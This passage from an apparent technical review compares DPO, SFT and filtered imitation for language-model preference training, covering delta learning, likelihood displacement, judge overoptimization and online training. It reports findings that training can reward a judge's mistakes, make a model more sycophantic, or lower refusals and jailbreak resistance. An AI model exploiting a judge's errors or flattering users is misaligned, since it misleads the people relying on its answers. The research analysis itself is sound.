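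The last two rows of the table compare continued SFT with a form of online DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones. The scores differ by less than 2 points on every benchmark, as Pan and colleagues had predicted. While the margins are small, the DPO weight is nearly constant, so the average update is close to SFT on the chosen answers, as in the linear-loss variant of SPIN. The small variation in the weight adds a mild pull toward the reference model.

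The ratio formula gives the end point of this online training. Putting the policy itself in the place of $\pi_l$ and solving gives

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_w(y)^{1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, online training with rejected answers drawn from the current policy is close to pure imitation. When the chosen answers come from the earlier ideal policy, which gives D 29% of the time, online training ends with D at 26%. If the rejected answers come from the frozen reference model instead, with everything else the same, DPO ends with D above 99.9%. Online training stops near the chosen distribution because, once the policy matches it, the chosen and rejected answers no longer differ on average. Answers from the frozen model still differ from the chosen ones at that point, so the policy can move far past the chosen distribution.

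SFT on the best answers also did nearly as well on AlpacaEval 2 as ordinary DPO with the worst answers as rejected (35.8 against 36.5), but it scored about 3 points lower on MMLU and IFEval and 5 points lower on TruthfulQA. Its MMLU and IFEval scores were slightly below the starting model's. These differences from DPO aren't negligible. The SFT run had twice the learning rate, which may explain part of them, and the rest comes from the rejected answers.

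### Gains from answers that are bad to imitate

Geng and colleagues asked whether DPO could help when nothing in the data was worth imitating. They took UltraFeedback and removed all answers from models rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The best remaining model was rated 1,091. They then trained two stronger models on the remaining answers, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, rated 1,103, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rated 1,176.

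The 8B model started with an average of 63.9 on eight benchmarks. It averaged 56.1 after SFT on the chosen answers, and 64.5 when trained instead with DPO on the same answers paired with the rejected ones. The 3B model started at 57.8 and averaged 54.0 with SFT and 59.0 with DPO. The gains from DPO are small, but the difference between the two methods is large. On IFEval, the 8B model started at 78.2 and scored 59.9 with SFT and 81.1 with DPO.

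In a second experiment, the model had no better answers to copy. The 8B model wrote the chosen answers itself, and the 3B model wrote the rejected ones. SFT on its own answers lowered the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 62.7, while DPO raised it to 64.3. When the labels were swapped, so that DPO preferred the smaller model's answers, the average was 63.2.

The clearest experiment measured the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the training answers and was told exactly how many headings to include. Before training on them, the model averaged 5.9 headings when asked for "bolded sections" without a number. After SFT on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it averaged 81.1. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost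 unchanged, at 6.1. The effect therefore depended on whether the preferred answer had more or fewer headings, and DPO on answers of this kind did not raise the count by itself.

SFT also overshot its data in one case, where a model trained on answers with nine headings averaged 24.6. Geng and colleagues don't explain this, and a few answers with very many headings could produce such an average. Still, preference training is not the only method that can take a model beyond its training answers.

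### Why the same chosen answers can raise or lower a model

The ratio formula explains the direction of all these DPO results. Suppose the number of headings in an answer follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts, with a mean of 5.9 for the reference model, 3 for the chosen answers and 2 for the rejected ones. For an answer with $k$ headings, $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is then proportional to $1.5^k$, so each extra heading multiplies the ratio by 1.5, however many the answer already has. The ideal DPO policy is also a Poisson distribution, with mean $5.9 \times 1.5^{1/\beta}$.

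| Mean headings, chosen | Mean headings, rejected | Ideal mean, $\beta = 1$ | Ideal mean, $\beta = 0.5$ | Measured by Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 81.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 5.9 (reference model's own) | 3.0 | 1.5 | – |

SFT moves the model toward the chosen answers, so training on three-heading answers lowers its heading count. DPO starts from the reference model and moves it in the direction from the rejected answers to the chosen ones. The first and last rows have the same chosen answers, but the count rises when the rejected answers have two headings and falls when they are the model's own. In the latter case, it falls to the level of the chosen answers at $\beta = 1$ and below that level at $\beta = 0.5$.

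This removes most of the conflict between the studies. In the case that Pan and colleagues emphasize, the rejected answers come from the reference model, so DPO amounts to imitating the chosen answers, and weak ones do harm. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the rejected answers come from something weaker than the model being trained, and the chosen answers only have to be better than the rejected ones. The "delta" in their "delta learning hypothesis" is this difference in quality.

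The distributions in the Poisson example overlap, so every number of headings appears among both the chosen and the rejected answers. But in the real experiment, every chosen answer had exactly three headings and every rejected one exactly two, so the ratio is infinite for three headings, zero for two, and undefined (zero divided by zero) for 81. Almost any real preference dataset has the same problem, because nearly every answer appears only once, as either chosen or rejected. The loss then has no minimum, and the formula doesn't determine how the policy treats any answer outside the data.

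What determines it is the way the neural network generalizes, and here one of Pan and colleagues' theorems is misleading. It holds that a DPO step leaves an answer's probability unchanged if that answer never appears in the data. Their proof adjusts the log-ratio of each answer separately. A real step adjusts parameters that all answers share, and for a small step of size $\eta$ on one pair, the log-probability of any other answer $y$ changes by about

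$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\cdot\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

This product is zero only if $y$'s gradient is perpendicular to the difference between the other two. An answer with many headings has more in common with a three-heading answer than with a two-heading one, so the product is probably positive. Geng and colleagues also measured the headings on prompts outside the training data, where the theorem would predict no change.

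The theorem fails even for a policy with one adjustable score per answer, because probabilities have to sum to one. With the same four answers, suppose training only on "D beats A" raises D's score by 1 and lowers A's by 1. B then moves from 30% to 39% and C from 15% to 19%, though neither is in the data, because A loses more probability than D gains. Pan and colleagues' advice that the data should include examples of the best answers may still be sound, but the theorem isn't a good reason for it.

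The 81 headings also show how preference training can overshoot. The pairs showed that three headings are better than two, but not when to stop adding them. In the example Geng and colleagues print, the trained model puts almost every word in bold, and the answer is nearly unreadable. They count this as a success because they had defined more headings as better, but few values are worth increasing without limit. A developer who wants a model to mention its uncertainty might prefer answers with one caveat to answers with none, and could get a model that qualifies every sentence. SFT on the one-caveat answers would at least train the model to give one caveat.

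### How two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from weak pairs is possible for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Each input is a random point in $d$ dimensions, and its correct label depends on which side of a plane it lies. A classifier is a direction in this space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the one perpendicular to the plane. Two teachers label every input, and the student trains to prefer the stronger teacher's label to the weaker one's.

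Averaged over the inputs, each step moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. Write each direction, scaled to length one, as a component along the truth plus an error perpendicular to it. The stronger teacher has more of the truth component, so the difference points partly toward the truth, even if both teachers are worse than the student. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the truth components of the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher, and $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ their errors. The first steps improve the student if

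$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\; e_0\cdot(e_c - e_r)$$

The left side is the useful signal, and the right side is large only when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. Random errors rarely do this in a space with many dimensions, because they are nearly perpendicular to one another. Geng and colleagues calculate that for a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs will help if $d$ is above 2,000.

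The improvement can be tiny, however. If all the errors in this example are perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. It then falls as the teachers' errors build up, and with endless training it ends at 57%, below both teachers. Imitating the stronger teacher alone would end at 70%. The proof also uses a loss with constant weights and no reference model, so nothing slows the student's training. The result therefore holds only if training stops at the right time. The proof shows that the effect can happen, but it doesn't explain the size of the gains in language models.

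### Weak pairs in full-scale training

Those gains can be substantial. To build Tülu 3's preference data, its developers collected answers from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without a judge to score them. The starting model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Training on Geng and colleagues' data raised that average to 63.4, while training on the original data raised it to 63.0.

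Some of the chosen answers were probably better than the student's own, since Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and the student scored only 31.2 before training. The Llama 3.2 pairs are a cleaner test on GSM8K, because the 3B model that wrote the chosen answers scores 75.7, slightly below the student's initial 76.0. Training the student to prefer those answers to a 1B model's raised its score to 81.5.

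Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers widened to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. This fits the earlier finding that making rejected answers even worse helps only to a limited extent. Better chosen answers also stopped helping much once the model writing them was as good as the student. Pan and colleagues started from the same model, yet their results are harder to reconcile with this finding. The benchmarks may explain some of the difference, because the quality of chosen answers mattered most on AlpacaEval 2, which is one of eleven scores in Geng and colleagues' evaluation but one of five in Pan and colleagues'. Two pairings made the student worse, both with the 72B model's answers chosen over those of another large model. In those runs, the probabilities of chosen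 and rejected answers both fell, a problem the next section discusses.

Models that differ in size can also differ in values. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.6 and the smaller 1.5B model 71.1. Training the student to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered its resistance from 90.1 to 74.7, while the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suggest that the student became less resistant because the preferred model was the less resistant of the two. That can't be the full explanation, because the student's resistance also fell, to 82.0, with the Llama pair, where the preferred model was the more resistant one.

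### Replications in 2026

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on mathematical reasoning and found the same difference between SFT and DPO. SFT on a weak 7B model's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse, but DPO with those solutions as the chosen answers and a 3B model's solutions as the rejected ones made it better. DPO gave a similar improvement when it used solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, with correct ones chosen and incorrect ones rejected.

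Lee and colleagues also built pairs from a single model's solutions, using every combination of correct and incorrect for the chosen and rejected answers. All four combinations improved on the base model's score of about 71.1, to between 71.9 and 73.0, even the one that preferred incorrect solutions to correct ones. They infer that the useful signal is in the quality of the reasoning more than in the final answer. But incorrect solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average, so the reversed pairs should then have done harm, as they did for Geng and colleagues. Some of the gain probably came from DPO on this kind of text, whichever answer was chosen.

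Weak pairs don't always help. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training on pairs from ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to use search, lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions. It also checked how often the larger model's answer was the better one by looking for exact matches with the correct answer. In only about a fifth of the pairs did one answer match and the other not, mostly because both answers were wrong in the rest. Within that fifth, the larger model was right in 84.5% to 89.1% of the pairs from search tasks but only about 66% of those from reasoning tasks.

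The strongest evidence against the recipe comes from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026). They took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge ranks answers from many models, and regenerated the answers with one fixed pair of models at a time. The original data raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by an average of 0.14 points. The original data also worked better for six other models with up to 8 billion parameters.

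Their explanation is that the model learns to tell the two generators apart. Suppose the model behind the chosen answers uses some stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the one behind the rejected answers uses it in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only that feature can guess which answer was chosen with accuracy

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected answers use bold text, bold text alone predicts the label 75% of the time, and adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't change that. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ reflects every difference between the two generators, and DPO doesn't separate the differences the developer cares about from the rest. For one pair of generators on GSM8K prompts, a simple classifier using only formatting separated chosen from rejected answers perfectly. During training on fixed pairs, the student also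 ranked the answers correctly much more often than it did on the original data, but it didn't get better at the benchmarks. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after DPO on pairs from a 32B and a 0.6B model, possibly because it too picked up an unintended difference between the generators.

Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences and train again, so there is only indirect evidence that those differences caused the failure. Their account also doesn't explain why Geng and colleagues did so well with fixed pairs, including on the 7B version of OLMo 2, where weak pairs slightly outperformed the original data (55.0 against 54.8). The two studies used different generators and mostly different students, and it isn't clear which difference mattered.

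They tested one prediction of their account. If a fixed pair of generators is the problem, drawing answers from more models should help, even without a judge. With nine generators, ranked roughly by benchmark scores, the average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2 1.5B. It rose slightly for a third student and fell slightly for a fourth, Mistral 7B. The judged data still produced much larger gains.

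## What can go wrong in preference training that filtered imitation avoids?

In two of Geng and colleagues' runs, the chosen answers became less probable during training, although the training was meant to favour them. Others had noticed this effect in DPO runs before *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named it likelihood displacement and showed that it can reverse the behaviour developers are trying to instil.

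### How the loss can improve while the chosen answer gets rarer

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall even when both become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability drops more. The SFT loss is the chosen answer's negative log-probability, so it falls only when that answer becomes more probable.

Whether both answers fall depends on how the network ties them together. Suppose a model can answer "Yes", "No" or "Never", and training can change only one quantity, $s$, the model's tendency to agree. Raising $s$ by 1 adds 1 to the score of "Yes", takes 1 from the score of "No" and takes 2 from the score of "Never". The developer trains on one pair, in which "No" beats "Never". Raising $s$ widens the gap between those two scores, so DPO raises $s$. With $\beta = 1$, this happens:

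| $s$ | DPO loss | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

The loss falls throughout, but a model trained to prefer "No" ends up answering "Yes" nine times out of ten. SFT on "No" would stop at $s \approx 0.14$, with "No" at 60.4%, because going further would make "No" less probable.

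Razin and colleagues saw a similar effect in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. Displacement was harmless when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to variants such as the lowercase "yes".

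Their explanation generalizes the toy case. A language model stores a vector for every token, and a token's score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. The chosen token's own score therefore falls if the product of the two vectors is larger than the chosen vector's squared length. In the toy case the vectors are the numbers −1 and −2, so the product is 2 and the squared length is 1. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues define a similar score, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

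$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states as it reads the chosen and the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained on five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, and in the lowest group it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure suggested earlier, did not predict the fall.

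In the most worrying experiment, DPO training intended to make models refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each write two answers to a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model labelled the refusals, and DPO trained each model to prefer refusals to other answers. The Llama model's refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the Gemma model's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on new prompts. Both models already refused often, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Like "No" and "Never", these answers were too similar for the preference between them to make the model safer. Pairs of two harmful answers had the same effect. SFT on the accepted refusals could not have lowered its loss this way, because it would have had to make those refusals more probable on average.

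### Where the lost probability goes

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) offer a general answer, which they call the squeezing effect. When training pushes one token down, the score of every other token rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. Suppose the possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and a step of size 1 pushes down the last. The new probabilities are 0.58, 0.28, 0.12 and 0.01. The rejected token loses less than 4 percentage points, but the most likely token gains 8, and the rest of that gain comes from the two tokens that were not rejected.

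In DPO, this happens only after the two answers diverge. While the preceding text is the same, the update on the chosen token cancels the effect that pushing down the rejected token has on all other tokens. Once the preceding text differs, the update on the chosen answer no longer offsets the push against the rejected one.

Ren and Sutherland tracked the probability of many kinds of answers while training small models with DPO. Almost all of them became less probable, including rephrasings of the chosen answer. The exception was the text formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answer. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is why models trained too long with DPO repeat themselves.

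The effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already improbable, so the researchers tried making it more probable before DPO. They ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, then ran DPO as usual. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one whose SFT had used only the chosen answers. After both models had gone through four passes of DPO, it won 69% of the comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

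Later work has qualified this account. Ren and Sutherland's proof covers a single update, and Wang and colleagues, in their study of negative learning, asked whether the effect persists over a whole run. At each stage of training, they measured whether the updates on chosen and on rejected answers moved the model toward the answers it would eventually give. When training used only rejected answers, the updates did move it toward them. In DPO, on prompts like those in the training data, most of this movement came from the updates on chosen answers. On prompts from a different dataset, the updates on rejected answers at first moved the model away from its final answers, and only later became the main source of movement toward them. Removing these updates early in training lowered the win rate, so they seem to restrain the model in a helpful way at that stage.

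*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a few outlier tokens, whose probability drops sharply, cause a significant part of the displacement. This is plausible because one token that becomes a thousand times less likely lowers an answer's log-probability as much as about 66 tokens that each lose a tenth of their probability. A drop in an answer's log-probability may therefore come from a few tokens the model has learned to avoid, while the probabilities of the other tokens barely change.

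Some reports of displacement use the term loosely. *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, describes DPO runs in which the chosen answers' implicit reward rises, then declines to about +2, while the rejected answers' falls to −25. But an implicit reward of +2 means that the chosen answers are still more probable than they were under the reference model. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the chosen answers' average log-probability before and after training, and by that definition these runs show none.

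### Is a falling probability always a fault?

Developers often run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO, so the reference model already imitates them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO should then be expected to make those answers less likely on average. The average log-ratio of policy to reference on the chosen answers is roughly minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. This average starts at zero and has to fall if the policy changes at all.

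The four-answer example supports them even without that first round of SFT. When both members of each pair come from the reference model, moving from that model to the exact ideal policy lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers by 0.18. Answer A makes up 35% of the chosen answers only because the reference model gives it so often, and the ideal policy correctly gives it less often. So a DPO run could work exactly as designed and still meet the definition of likelihood displacement.

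The harm from displacement depends on where the probability goes. Open-ended conversation allows many good answers, and some of them can gain the displaced probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that few answers to a mathematical problem are correct, so displacement can do more harm there, and it cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Unsafe requests are similar if refusal is the only acceptable kind of answer.

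### Why the rejected answers have so much influence

A chosen answer's probability can't exceed 1, but a rejected answer's can keep shrinking toward 0, so a policy can reach a low DPO loss even while making the chosen answer less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a reference model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, a policy that raises the chosen answer to 0.9 and halves the rejected one has a loss of 0.20. A policy that cuts the chosen answer to 0.04 and the rejected one to 0.0001 has a loss of 0.01, although it gives some other answer 96% of the time.

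*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a tiny network with four prompts and ten possible answers. The chosen answers gained probability at first, then lost it along with the rejected ones, while answers outside the data gained. Both papers attribute this to the gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. This explanation overstates the instability, because training adjusts the network's token scores, not its probabilities directly, and DPO's gradient on the score of any one token at any one position never exceeds $\beta$ in size. The two answers' weights are also equal in size, so the imbalance comes from how far each answer can move.

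Without a fading weight like DPO's, this instability does occur in practice. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* tests this on Llama 3 8B with school mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and training gave right ones a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, with no KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE on this fixed set improved the model at first and then ruined it. By the end, most of its solutions no longer contained the phrase that introduces the final answer. Although the rewards depended only on correctness, the updates against wrong solutions had pushed the model away from intelligible text.

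The remedy in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* is to shrink the weight on a wrong answer as it becomes rarer. If $\mu(y)$ is the answer's probability under the model that wrote the data, the weights are

$$+1 \ \text{ for a right answer}, \qquad -\min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\right) \ \text{ for a wrong one}$$

A wrong answer that is now ten times rarer than in the data has a weight of only −0.1. A fixed negative weight removes the upper limit on the objective, and the taper also restores that limit. Once an answer is rarer than in the data, its penalty equals its current probability, so removing it altogether improves the objective only by that amount. Training stayed stable with the taper.

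Filtered cloning is stable too, because it discards the wrong answers. But in the same experiments it reached substantially lower accuracy, mostly because it left more problems that the model rarely or never solved. The best results came when right answers had 10% to 20% of the total weight. In a later test over several rounds, the developers kept one right answer per problem out of 64 attempts and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for a uniform sample. Discarding wrong answers therefore lowers accuracy, at least where a checker can reliably identify them.

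### Over-optimizing an imperfect judge

Displacement could happen even with perfect labels. A separate problem is that no judge is perfect, so training hard enough for a high score eventually rewards the judge's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using one reward model in place of the human judges and training a second one on its labels. They then optimized against the second model and tracked the first model's score. The relation between the two scores followed a different curve under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n selection.

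DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same kind of curve. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the win rate against human summaries roughly followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Quality rises with distance from the reference model, peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls. Many runs with a weak KL penalty peaked after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little decline.

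For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs predicted the quality of its answers. Rafailov and colleagues contrast this with ordinary supervised training, where loss predicts quality better. A developer who runs DPO therefore has to generate answers and judge them to know when to stop training.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same summarization task and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with those of the starting model. The table gives win rates in percent for DPO and two alternatives explained below.

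| Passes through the data | DPO | Chi-squared (χPO) | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

With DPO, 99.6% of the chosen answers that became less probable in the first pass became even less probable in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, only 4.2% did. No method did much better than 50%, so the model apparently could learn little from this data, and the methods that changed it least were the safest.

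Best-of-n selection limits the change in advance. An answer can win only if it is among the $n$ samples, so one round can multiply its probability by at most $n$. The KL divergence from the reference model therefore can't exceed $\log n$, and a more careful calculation lowers the limit to

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the model that generated the answers is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.2 for best of 64 and 5.9 for best of 1,000. For a filter that accepts a fifth of the answers, the limit is $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. DPO on pairs with one label each has no such limit. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value Pipano and colleagues used, the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers must differ by 300 for the margin to reach 3.

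But the limit applies to one round. Suppose the judge mistakenly gives its top score to a kind of flawed answer that the model writes once in a thousand attempts. One exact round of best-of-4 raises the frequency of that answer from 0.1% to about 0.4%. Five rounds are equivalent to a single round of best-of-1,024, which raises it to about 64%.

### Remedies and their objectives

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen answers, a method often called DPO+NLL (for negative log-likelihood):

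$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\big]$$

This deliberately makes preference training partly supervised. The weight on the chosen answer becomes $\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ stays constant throughout training. At the common settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, training starts with a weight of 1.05 on the chosen answer and −0.05 on the rejected one, so the model mostly imitates the chosen answer and is pushed slightly away from the rejected one. Cho and colleagues find the method sensitive to $\alpha$. In their example, values of 0.1 and below do not fix DPO's problem, and a value of 10 pulls the policy far from the reference model.

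In the toy case with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the SFT term stops the fall of "No" at 56%, but "Yes" still rises from 10% to 27%. Similarly, in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals by more. Refusals fell again once they kept more than about 15% of the pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs at all. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them in a curriculum and outperformed both DPO+NLL and the next remedy on UltraFeedback.

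DPO-Positive penalizes the policy only when the chosen answer becomes less probable than under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\,-\hat r_\theta(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

With $\lambda = 5$, "No" stops at 59% in the toy case. Cho and colleagues object that the loss can still approach zero if the policy eliminates the rejected answer, even if the chosen answer becomes no more likely. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's, so making that answer rarer soon barely lowers the loss. For a single pair, if the loss never rises, the fraction of its original probability that the chosen answer loses can't exceed the policy's share of the mixture.

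Chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, changes the penalty for leaving the reference model. Let $t = \pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. DPO's loss compares $\log t$ for the two answers, and χPO's compares $t + \log t$:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[t_w + \log t_w\big] - \beta\big[t_l + \log t_l\big]\Big)$$

The extra term comes from adding a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty, which heavily penalizes large increases in probability. For the four answers at $\beta = 1$, this lowers D's probability under the ideal policy from 0.293 to 0.116.

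χPO gives only limited protection against falling probabilities. Pipano and colleagues prove that minimizing the DPO loss also solves a version of the RLHF problem in which the penalty covers only the answers in the data. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, the solutions to that version cut every answer in the data to at most 37% of its reference probability. For χPO, the limit is 57%. Their own loss, SquaredPO, compares $(\log t)/t$ between answers, where $t$ is an answer's probability divided by its reference probability. This raises the limit to 100%, so it no longer forces the probabilities down. They proved that a limit of at least 100% is necessary to prevent the drop, but not that it is sufficient, and chosen answers still became somewhat rarer in their experiments.

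The win rates above also make SquaredPO look slightly better than it is, because the same $\beta$ has a different effect in each loss. At $\beta = 0.01$, SquaredPO reaches a margin of 3 once the rejected answer's log-ratio has fallen to about −4.3, while DPO reaches it only when the gap between the two answers' log-ratios is 300. DPO with a larger $\beta$ would also have changed the model less.

### What filtered imitation gets wrong

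SFT also has side effects. Ren and Sutherland found that training on a good answer at first made the rejected answer to the same question slightly more probable too, because the two resemble each other. It also raised the probability of answers to other questions in the training data, and this effect lasted. They suggest this is one way fine-tuning makes models hallucinate, since the model may reuse a fact or phrase from an unrelated answer.

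A filter also lets through any flaw that its judge doesn't score. If 30% of a model's answers flatter the user and the judge checks only whether the facts are right, about 30% of the accepted answers will be flattering, unless flattery is correlated with accuracy. Imitating those answers will then preserve the flattery, however many rounds the developers run.

Repeated rounds of training can reduce variety even when the judge rates good answers equally. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, each with a 50% probability, and every round fits the model exactly to four accepted answers. Some samples will contain three of one and one of the other, and the next round starts from that imbalance. The chance that two new answers differ falls by a quarter per round on average, from 50% to 12% after five rounds. An answer that drops out of the sample never comes back. Real models lose variety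 more slowly because they learn from many prompts at once, and retraining the base model on answers pooled from all rounds slows the loss further.

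## Why does training on a model's own fresh answers do better than training on a fixed dataset?

Several of the failures above arise because DPO keeps training on answers that the model no longer gives. A natural remedy is to train on new answers from the current model instead. These answers need labels, and human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers usually fit a reward model to their existing preference pairs and use its scores to label the new answers.

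Training on a model's fresh answers ("online" or "on-policy" training) keeps beating training on the fixed pairs ("offline" training), which is puzzling. No person judges the new answers, and the reward model contains nothing about people's preferences that isn't already in the pairs. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, no computation on a dataset can add information about whatever produced it. Fitting a reward model can only lose some of that information, and sampling from the policy can't restore it. Under the ideal conditions described earlier, the two approaches even have the same solution.

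### Measuring the gap

Swamy and colleagues compared training on fresh answers with training on a fixed dataset, keeping everything else as similar as they could. They used Pythia, a family of open models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the task was to summarize forum posts in at most 53 tokens. They first trained each model with SFT on about 117,000 example summaries. For the offline run, they then used DPO for one pass over about 93,000 human preference pairs.

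For the online run, they trained a reward model on the same pairs. It started from the same SFT model, with one extra layer to output a score. The SFT model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became the chosen and rejected answers in a new dataset. They ran DPO on this dataset with the same settings and number of steps. The SFT model wrote all the summaries before training began, so even this run was only partly on-policy.

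With GPT-4o as the judge, the online run's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the preference data, and every run was repeated with three random seeds. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the original pairs did. The online models also scored better on the training objective, so the gap isn't just due to how GPT-4o judges answers.

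### Five explanations and their tests

Fresh answers may be valuable in themselves, because feedback on what a model writes is more useful than feedback on what it doesn't. Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has specified how this would work, and that anyone with a reward model could in principle compute the best policy without sampling, by working backwards from every finished summary. But nobody can run that computation over every possible summary, which weakens the objection. In practice, the sampled answers determine which parts of the reward model affect the policy.

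Another possible explanation is that DPO on fixed data fails to keep the policy close to the reference model. They reply that both runs had the same form of penalty for moving away from that model, and that SimPO does well without a reference model. They also point to experiments, described below, in which an explicit penalty computed on fresh answers narrowed the gap but did not close it.

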